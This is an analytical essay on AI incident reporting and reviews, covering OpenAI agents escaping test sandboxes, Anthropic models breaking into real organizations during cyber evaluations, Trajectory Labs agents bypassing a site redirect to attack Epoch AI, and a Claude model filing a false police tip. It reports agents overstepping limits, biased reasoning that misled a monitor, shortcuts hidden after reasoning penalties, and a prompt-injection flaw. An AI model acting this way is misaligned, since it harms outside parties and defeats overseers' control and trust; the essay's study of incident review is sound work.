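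In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities, but the EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report at all, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding. The AI Office's investigation may show whether OpenAI followed the rules, but that wouldn't explain why its staff let the test continue.

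Reporting quickly and investigating thoroughly can also conflict. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologized, saying it should have shared preliminary findings rather than wait to complete its investigation. A short first notice, followed by a full analysis, would avoid this problem.

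### The White House and the October practices

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. But in early October, after Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own, the president's new Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a reporting process.

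On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover the stages of preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test AI models.

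The agencies use the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, such as someone who tricks the agent with hidden instructions. It does not require harm to anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

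Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had something to report well before the break-in at Hugging Face. The unauthorized internet access in May and the takeover of the internal service in June were probably both control incidents. An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8 could count as a near miss. By contrast, SB 53's definition did not cover even the break-in.

According to Hoefer, the agencies want a developer to preserve evidence after an incident, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and reconstruct what the agents did. They then want it to carry out a root cause analysis, write an after-action report and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. OpenAI strengthened its controls before the July 7 restart, but agents still got out. The agencies also call for developers to verify containment, which should mean looking for other ways out as well as closing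 the one the agents used.

The practices create channels for sharing information with the three agencies, but a developer can decline to use them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating NIST's cybersecurity guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers and users. Those changes would not make reporting compulsory either.

### GovAI's seven proposals

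GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 18 by Zaheed Kara, proposes turning much of this into law. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends that lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
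- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbors that encourage early and candid reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

If the law had covered evaluations and near misses, it would have applied to the May and June events. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know, when it published its first account, whose agents had attacked it. Data rules might have spared Wijk and colleagues from reconstructing the times of individual actions, which were missing from the transcripts. And a regulator could check whether OpenAI carries out its repairs, whereas nobody could make the Philadelphia agencies carry out theirs after the Lex Street review.

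Near misses would need to be defined carefully. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. A developer running tens of thousands of agents might have a great many such events. It could log them all and send the government only those in which an agent got past a control, with a count of the rest.

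Independent investigation would add the most to what OpenAI has published. Wijk and colleagues were independent in that OpenAI did not pay them or choose their conclusions, but it decided which dates they could cover, and they needed its agreement on their questions. A legally required investigation should let the investigators choose the dates and questions. They should also be able to interview the staff who were on call on June 27 and read the messages those staff sent at the time. The company would still have a fair claim to keep model weights and unfixed security flaws secret, so someone else should rule on disputed redactions.

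### The case for and against a safe harbor

Hoefer explains why developers might withhold information. A candid report could show what failed, what engineers knew and when. That would help others prevent the next incident, but it would also help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. California's attorney general has already announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. OpenAI said least about its staff's decisions, as we would expect if legal risk discouraged candor, though the company may not have finished that part of its review.

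"Safe harbor" can mean two different things here. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal, suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, which a law could do by limiting how others may use the report. A broader safe harbor could excuse the company from responsibility for the incident itself.

The case against the broader version is strong. Developers have little liability to escape. Fischer and Presta point out that the federal computer crime law requires intentional access, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says penalties under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation. An immune developer would also have less reason to stop a risky test, and Hugging Face or its users could lose any claim to compensation.

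Even limits on the use of reports have a drawback. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, so an outsider may be unable to prove carelessness without the company's own analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published reports without a safe harbor, which suggests that companies will disclose some things without one. But both chose which incidents to write about, and this evidence leaves out any company that stayed silent.

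A limited test could follow the aviation model. Investigators' conclusions and employees' statements to them would be kept out of lawsuits, but the logs and underlying facts could still be used in court, and the company could still be held liable. People harmed could still obtain records and question employees under oath. A company that destroyed evidence or hid an incident would lose the protection.

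The trial should measure whether developers report more near misses, report them sooner, and explain decisions like the one on June 27. If developers accept the protection but still leave such decisions out of their reports, lawmakers should end it.

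## Anthropic's evaluation incidents: an explanation that had to be revised

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had reached the internet during tests. On July 30 it reported that the models had entered the systems of three organizations, and it mainly blamed test environments left open to the internet. Six weeks later it disclosed a fourth case and withdrew part of that explanation.

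### Four intrusions and a search that missed one

All four cases arose in cybersecurity exercises from Irregular, an outside testing firm. Each exercise asked the model to attack a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look, and the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards used in Anthropic's public products.

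The table draws on that report and on a longer one that Anthropic published on September 9.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Lost its target, tried to give up, then entered an outside party's system | The model used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
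| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

Anthropic began its search and stopped all cybersecurity tests on July 23, and it found the first three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular on July 27 and tried to contact the three organizations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

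That search covered 141,006 test runs but relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. It contained the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe, although Claude may have blind spots when it reviews other Claude models.

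### From a faulty test to faulty reasoning

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own behavior). Anthropic reasoned that because the prompt had ruled out internet access, the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulations. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognizing a real company, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

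A test in Britain soon showed that open internet access could not be the whole explanation. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

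By August 31, Anthropic was blaming both poor operational security and problems in the models, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The September report describes two such problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

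Anthropic still thinks none of the four intrusions would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet. The revised explanation therefore keeps the lack of isolation as a cause and adds contributing causes. But it also means that isolating test environments is not a complete fix, because many agents need internet access to do their ordinary work. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

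According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers who examined alarming behavior by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's first explanation of its evaluation incidents was fairly benign, but further investigation weakened it.

### Rerunning the incidents with altered evidence

Anthropic tested the models' stated beliefs by restarting the models partway through the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw and recording what they did next. Wijk and colleagues had been unable to run this test on the main model in the OpenAI incident.

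| Model | What Anthropic changed | Continued without the change | Continued with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictional | 94.5% | 100% |
| Internal research model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
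| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | 69% | 23%, mostly just reading |

When Mythos 5 saw the added signs, it wrote that the target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from 11 percent, but it was just as likely to go ahead. It gave up its original route only when shown an explicit written statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns. A mistaken belief about the environment therefore cannot fully explain what it did.

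The internal research model did respond to evidence that a company was real, but it backed off in only 5.5 percent of the unedited reruns. The restraint that encouraged Anthropic in July may therefore have been luck. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was a real company, so further evidence of that made little difference. It mostly stopped when it learned it did not have permission.

In July, Anthropic gave much the same explanation for all three models. The reruns suggest that each model had a different problem, so one fix may not work for all of them.

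The results also weaken the case for one of the fixes Anthropic suggested in July, a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic added these reminders close to the harmful actions, so the test does not show how well a rule stated at the start would work. But the original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and a rule stated once could lose its effect long before the end.

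Giving the model a way to quit looks more promising. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and in every rerun the model quit within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command for ending the task did not work. Fixing that command would change the test itself, so it is a better corrective action than another warning in the prompt.

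The reruns have limits. They started from transcripts in which the model was often already misbehaving, which may have made it more likely to continue. A Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems in the longer reruns, and language models graded the results. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### The model's own account as evidence

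In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on what the models wrote as they worked. It said the error was partly due to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. A first report could have given the known facts and left the cause open.

Members of Congress had raised the same objection a month earlier. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released on August 10, Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 colleagues noted that Anthropic's explanation seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior. The lawmakers asked whether the company had done any other analysis, such as rerunning the incidents with changes.

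In a later test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1 percent during the incident. The gap is partly due to Anthropic asking the copies whether the evidence was real, which nobody had asked Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 had not just ignored the issue, because it had described 72 percent of the evidence as part of a simulation.

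Mythos 5's answers also changed as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model chose its plan, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published the harmful software, almost none did. Tools for reading the model's internal state gave weak hints that it was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic does not treat these hints as decisive.

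Anthropic's first investigators gave too much weight to the model's written explanation, and so did one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

This resembles treating a confession as proof, though Anthropic does not make the comparison with police work. In both cases, investigators accept a statement from whoever carried out the act and then let it affect how they interpret everything else. How they ask questions can also shape the answers. Opus 4.7 said in 75 percent of answers that it had permission to enter the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model conceded every time that it had none.

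The comparison fails in several ways:

- A confession incriminates the person who makes it, but the models' statements excused them. Anthropic's mistake was closer to believing an alibi without checking it.
- The models wrote their reasoning as they acted, before anyone questioned them. A false confession usually comes out of an interrogation.
- DNA can establish that someone who confessed was innocent. In these incidents everyone knew which model had acted, and the dispute was over why. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.
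- Investigators can rerun a model hundreds of times with different evidence, which they cannot do with a suspect.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists it among the useful records missing from public incident data. But investigators should treat it as a lead to test, especially because models can be deceptive. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents at several companies deliberately acted against users' intentions, and some of these agents tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic found no such attempts in its four cases.

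Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers than reruns, so Anthropic still trusts those more. But familiarity does not make a method accurate, and the reruns provided some of the best evidence against the July explanation.

### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence if training teaches a model to leave things out. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

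Similarly, Dekker warns that fear stops people from reporting bad news. A hospital that disciplines nurses for errors they report themselves should expect fewer reports, whether or not the nurses make fewer errors. In both cases the penalty falls on disclosure, so disclosure can decline faster than the behavior being disclosed.

The causes of the silence may be different. A nurse decides to keep quiet because they expect to be punished. A model can omit penalized text without fear or a plan to deceive, because training has made that text less likely. The nurse will also remember the error and might describe it later in a confidential interview, whereas a model may leave no record of its reasons. However, a developer can remove the penalty and retrain the model. A hospital has no equivalent option, because its staff will remember that it fired a colleague.

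The results of one Anthropic test were closer to the human pattern. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. The Lex Street team also promised confidentiality to encourage candor, and it kept that promise, whereas Anthropic's researchers read the answers. An agency that broke such a promise to its employees would find them less candid the next time.

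Google gives the training run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The National Patient Safety Foundation's ban on using review findings for discipline has a similar purpose. Both rules protect a source of evidence but still let the organization act on misconduct it discovers in another way.

### A training decision that Anthropic regrets

Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it did identify one decision as a mistake. When it trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped.

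Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a midpoint with a wider set of these exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

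The version Anthropic chose also differed in that its training penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. This might have made the model less likely to check whether it had permission, but Anthropic does not report testing this.

Anthropic is more candid about a staff decision in its account than OpenAI is anywhere in its reports. It describes what evidence staff had at the time and why they made their choice, so readers can judge the decision without relying on hindsight.

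In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right in this test, so the results may not show how they would treat real systems.

### What Congress asked about the logs and the testing firm

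Anthropic has published much less about how the test environments came to be open to the internet. In August, Casar and his colleagues asked whether Anthropic had verified Irregular's environment and why Irregular had not detected the incidents. They also asked how Irregular logged and monitored the tests, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review the logging and monitoring.

Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, saying that the company had released no logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He cited the signs that OpenAI staff had seen in May and asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, whether they had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He presented this as a repeat of an earlier question, but that question had asked only whether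 anyone had warned the company of the risk.

Anthropic answered some of this in its two reports. In July it wrote that neither company knew of the open connection before the review, and that both could have examined transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This suggests that some network logs existed, but it does not establish who was supposed to read them. Someone could also have seen strange traffic without understanding it, as happened at OpenAI. In September, Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its reruns, but did not say who was responsible for the logs. Casar had set a deadline of September 15, and no later reply appears to be public.

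The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular thanked Anthropic for its transparency and that both companies said they were still investigating. In its July report, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This approach is generous to Irregular, but it leaves the "misunderstanding" unexplained. Without assigning blame, a sentinel event review would ask both companies together what each thought the other had checked.

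METR's independent review might provide an answer. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, but Anthropic's description of them does not mention Irregular's staff or records. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

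Even a thorough review may leave outsiders with little evidence to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. On those grounds, it would be harder to justify withholding an account of who was supposed to check the internet connection.

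## Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI: two published accounts of one incident

METR can publish only what Anthropic allows, but an organization whose website is attacked has its own records and can describe them without anyone's permission. In October 2026, AI agents being tested by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each organization published its own account on November 13.

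### An impossible task and a real website

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events in October, none of which gave the agents access to private data. The technology adviser Mark Neely summarizes Epoch's and Trajectory's accounts in an essay, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026). Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to stop or give up. They searched Epoch's site for benchmark answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden entry points, tried to slip commands into the site's database, and posed as Epoch employees by name and job title.

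Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to the site twice. The first attack and the two returns may be Epoch's three events.

Nobody was harmed, so the incident resembles a near miss. But under the definitions US agencies published in October, the returns would probably count as full control incidents, because the agents got around a limit Trajectory had set.

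The returns are also hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Anthropic had first said that its models mistook real systems for simulations, but Trajectory's agents could tell the copy from the original and chose the original. They may still have recognized the real website without realizing that their actions could affect the people at Epoch who run it.

### Pressure that may have been part of the test

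Trajectory's agents were told never to give up, and an investigator could easily name that instruction as the root cause. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that none of its models had solved, and that one of Anthropic's models reliably quit a broken task once it knew it could do so without penalty.

But Epoch calls the test an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. An evaluator may deliberately put agents under pressure to see whether they break rules when they cannot succeed honestly. Softening the prompt could then remove the behavior the test was meant to find. A better fix would keep the pressure and prevent the agents from reaching anyone else's systems.

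The local copy was a step in that direction, but it failed because the agents could still connect to the real site. They used its numerical address, which suggests that the redirection covered only the site's name and left the connection open. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July when it closed one route to the internet and its agents found another. Blocking the connection would be a stronger corrective action than making the copy more convincing, because it would work even if the agents knew where they were.

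The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a change of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions. But since the incident with Mythos 5, it no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber testing, Anthropic reported in October. Some tests will still need the internet, and for those the evaluator has to limit which sites the agents can reach.

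Trajectory or another evaluator could find out how much the order never to stop mattered by rerunning the test in an isolated environment with four groups of agents. Two groups would get the impossible task, one with the order never to stop and the other with permission to quit. The other two would get the same two instructions with a task that can be completed. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the impossible task.

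### The manager on medical leave

Neely reports that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. The Lex Street case had a similar gap when a supervisory post was vacant. In both, a safeguard depended on one person, and the work continued without that person.

In Reason's terms, the latent condition is an arrangement in which oversight lapses when one person is absent. The manager's medical leave is a poor candidate for a root cause, because any manager may need leave, and a review that stopped there would come close to blaming someone for taking it. Reviewers would ask which duties the manager had, who took them over, and whether that person knew about the test and had the authority to stop it.

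They would also need to compare the dates of the manager's leave with the dates of the three events, because the leave cannot explain an event that happened while the manager was at work. Trajectory redirected the agents at some point, so it also matters what its staff knew then and whether anyone checked afterwards that the agents had stayed on the copy. A manager who was at work but was told only that the problem was fixed might also have let the test continue.

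Naming a deputy would help, but the deputy could also be away or distracted. A more reliable rule would be to pause the test automatically unless someone with the authority to stop it confirms at set times that they are watching. The agents would then stop if that person were unexpectedly absent.

### Epoch's three standards for evaluators

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the evaluation industry. Neely lists them as informed consent before testing, active monitoring during testing and full reporting afterward.

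Asking for consent is useful when the evaluator can predict which outside systems the agents will use. A website's owner could refuse, set limits, or provide a separate copy of the site and a person to call. For the consent to be informed, the evaluator would have to explain that the agents might attack the site, since permission to read public pages would not cover that. But evaluators have to rely on isolation to protect organizations that nobody expected the agents to reach. OpenAI had not planned a test on Hugging Face, so it would have had no reason to ask for consent.

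Active monitoring means that somebody can notice what the agents are doing and stop it while the test is running. Recording transcripts for later would not be enough, since one of Anthropic's four intrusions went unnoticed from January until August even though the transcript existed all along. The monitor should watch what the agents do on the network as well as what they write, because written justifications can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did.

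Full reporting would fill a gap in the law. Neely writes that no regulator required either account or had a mandate to ask for one, and the existing reporting rules for AI developers mostly leave out near misses. The affected organization needs a report first, and quickly, so it can check its systems. A public report can follow once the evaluator knows more about the causes.

Neely expects private practice of this kind to come before regulation. The essay's precedents are Lloyd's Register, which insurers funded in the nineteenth century to learn which ships would sink, and Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers funded in 1894 to test electrical devices. The comparison also shows that voluntary standards need backers who stand to lose money, as those insurers did on a bad ship or a dangerous device. For AI evaluators, the nearest equivalent may be the developers and others who pay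 for tests. They could require the three standards in their contracts, although a developer that wants quick results may prefer an evaluator with fewer rules.

### Separate accounts or a joint review

Two voluntary accounts, one from each side, come closer to a sentinel event review than a report by one company does. They also have an advantage over the Lex Street report, which every agency had to approve, because each party publishes its own account and neither can veto the other's findings.

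The drawback of two separate accounts is that readers have to reconcile them. A website's owner can normally see which requests arrived and when, but not the instructions behind them. An evaluator normally has the instructions and the agents' transcripts, but may not know how the website's systems responded or how much work the incident caused its owner. In a sentinel event review, a neutral moderator would combine both sets of records into one timeline. If Epoch's server had logged a request that appeared in none of Trajectory's transcripts, the participants would know that the transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity.

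The participants would then agree on a list of contributing causes. Trajectory and Epoch could each describe their own part accurately and still leave out a cause that involves both, such as a warning that one sent and the other did not understand. A full review would also include the models' developers, who could examine whether training had made the agents more likely to behave this way.

Follow-up matters as much as the analysis. By early December, only three weeks had passed since publication, too soon to judge whether any repair had worked. Someone would need to check later whether Trajectory's tests now stop when nobody is supervising them, and whether other evaluators have adopted Epoch's standards.

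### Why Trajectory may have been candid

Neely attributes the candor to "the certainty that the other party would publish". A firm that expects the other side to describe an attack has little to gain from hiding it, and may look worse if it tries. Publication on the same day fits this explanation, but also fits an agreement between two organizations that both wanted to be open.

The explanation works best for facts that the other side can see. Epoch could detect strange requests to its website, but it could not learn from its server logs that a manager at Trajectory was on leave. Trajectory disclosed that anyway. OpenAI had to expect a detailed account from Hugging Face, but it said little about its own staff's decisions. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the two organizations it reached had not noticed. The prospect of another account may therefore encourage a company to admit that an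 incident happened, but it is neither necessary for that nor enough to make the company explain its internal failures.

The lack of serious harm probably made it easier for Trajectory to be open. No private data was stolen and nobody was hurt, so it had less reason to fear that an admission would become evidence in a costly lawsuit. Hollway and Grunwald recommend reviewing near misses partly for this reason. Neely adds that both organizations had reputational reasons to be open. These were stronger for Trajectory, which sells evaluations and needs clients to trust its account of what happened in them. Epoch risked less because it was describing an attack on itself.

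Neely accepts that two reports are limited evidence and that self-reporting has failed before. If two organizations settled a similar incident privately, it would not appear in any comparison. The case suggests that an evaluator can publicly describe an organizational failure without a safe harbor, at least when the harm is small. It gives much less reason to expect the same from a company whose agents have injured someone.

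## A step-by-step review of an AI incident: the false homicide tip

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI published separate accounts of the attack on Epoch's website. In another case from 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. This case would suit a joint review because the tip did little harm, Anthropic and the police agree that it was an error, and the police department already took part in the Lex Street review. Nobody appears to have planned a sentinel event review of the tip, but such a review could follow the Lex Street procedure.

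### What the model sent to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip through the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

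The message went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and homicide investigators never received it. Although it named nobody, a detective who already had a suspect could have read it as a sighting of that person.

Anthropic wrote in its report that Haiku 4.5 had been "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

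Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the police made the tip public on October 9. Anthropic published its report the same day.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behavior. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the intrusions it disclosed in July and September, and calls their real-world impact minimal. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false homicide tip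 "unacceptable".

### Twenty visa applications

An Anthropic model had also applied for visas. It submitted one application for a nonimmigrant visa in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website, according to a department official interviewed for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic told the department about the applications on October 8.

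Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the model submitted incomplete visa applications after practice environments failed to load. If so, the failed practice pages led the visa model to a live page, and the tip had a different trigger, since Haiku 4.5 was working on live pages by design. Ending the run whenever a practice page fails to load would have prevented the visa applications but not the tip. Reviewers should therefore build a separate timeline for each event before they look for shared causes.

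### The Lex Street procedure applied to the tip

The middle column of the table gives what was known by early December 2026. The last column is a proposal.

| Step | Known | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Define the event | The tip was false, and Anthropic found it 72 days later | Review both the tip and the delay |
| Choose the parties and a moderator | Police officials have met Anthropic representatives | Include whoever runs the website, and a moderator neither side controls |
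| Preserve the logs | Anthropic has the model's instructions, and the police have the time of the message | Secure both sides' records at once |
| Build the timeline | The dates of the tip, its discovery and its disclosure | Add who knew what, and when |
| Interview staff | Anthropic and the police have made public statements | Hold voluntary, confidential interviews |
| Agree on causes | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms | Test this cause and look for others |
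| Match causes to corrective actions | Anthropic has restricted live web access in evaluations | Give each action a named person and a date |
| Publish | Anthropic has published its own report | Publish a joint report that lets either side disagree |
| Check the effect | Anthropic announced its changes only in October | Measure the results after six months |

### Defining the event and choosing the reviewers

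Reviewers should include in the event the 72 days Anthropic took to find the false tip, because the police objected to that delay. If reviewers define the event only as a false tip, they will study the model and its instructions, and may miss causes of the delay elsewhere in the company.

Participants can accept this definition, and agree that police should not receive invented witness statements, even if they disagree about whether the tip was a "control incident" under the US agencies' October guidance. Anthropic could argue that it was not, because Haiku 4.5 broke none of the limits in its instructions.

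The White House's Super Intelligence Force described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Curi and colleagues. Fraud usually implies an intention to deceive, so this wording would make it harder to promise Anthropic's staff a review without blame. "The model submitted a fabricated statement" is just as accurate and does not imply a motive.

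Police officials have already met with Anthropic, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). For a full review, Anthropic should send the people who designed the task, monitored the model and decided when to notify the police. The police should send someone from the homicide unit and someone who manages the website. The police have not said publicly which murder the tip concerned, but a liaison officer could privately tell the victim's family about it and ask whether they want to contribute to the review.

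The Quattrone Center would be an obvious moderator, since it led the Lex Street review. But it has worked closely with one of the parties, and its expertise is in criminal justice rather than AI. It could work with a technical investigator who has no contract with Anthropic. A foundation or public agency could pay both, so that neither Anthropic nor the police could end the review by withdrawing funding.

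### Preserving the logs

Anthropic should secure its records as soon as it discovers an incident, without waiting for the parties to choose a moderator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic evidently kept the records of this internal work for longer. If a customer's agent had sent the same tip, Anthropic might have deleted the log before anyone looked for it.

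They suggest storing logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions or using someone's account to buy things. Submitting forms to police or government websites would be a sensible addition to that list.

Anthropic holds most of the evidence, including the model's transcript, its training records and the messages staff sent each other. The police have only the tip and their website's records. Without the rest, an investigator may not be able to tell what needs repair. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, let attackers hide instructions in an email and get Copilot to reveal private data. Ezell and his co-authors could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or had recognized them and obeyed anyway, and each explanation would call for a different repair.

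Without the transcript, reviewers of the false tip would face the same problem. As in the Lex Street review, each side could give sensitive documents only to the moderator. But the technical investigator should also read the originals, so that the reviewers do not have to rely on one person's summary. The police records provide a limited outside check on Anthropic's logs, because the time and text of the tip should match in both.

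### What the timeline already raises

Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for intrusions five days after the false tip, and disclosed the first three on July 30. Yet a model submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications in August. The most useful question for reviewers to ask is whether anyone considered checking other kinds of work in which models could reach live websites.

Anthropic's later scan of 481 million transcripts also covered many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. There are three ways it could have failed to bring the tip to light before September 28:

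- The scan did not include the transcript, so future scans need wider coverage.
- The scan included the transcript but did not flag it, so Anthropic needs a better detector.
- The scan flagged the transcript, but the review treated it as too minor to pursue, so Anthropic needs a lower threshold for telling the people affected.

### Interviewing the staff

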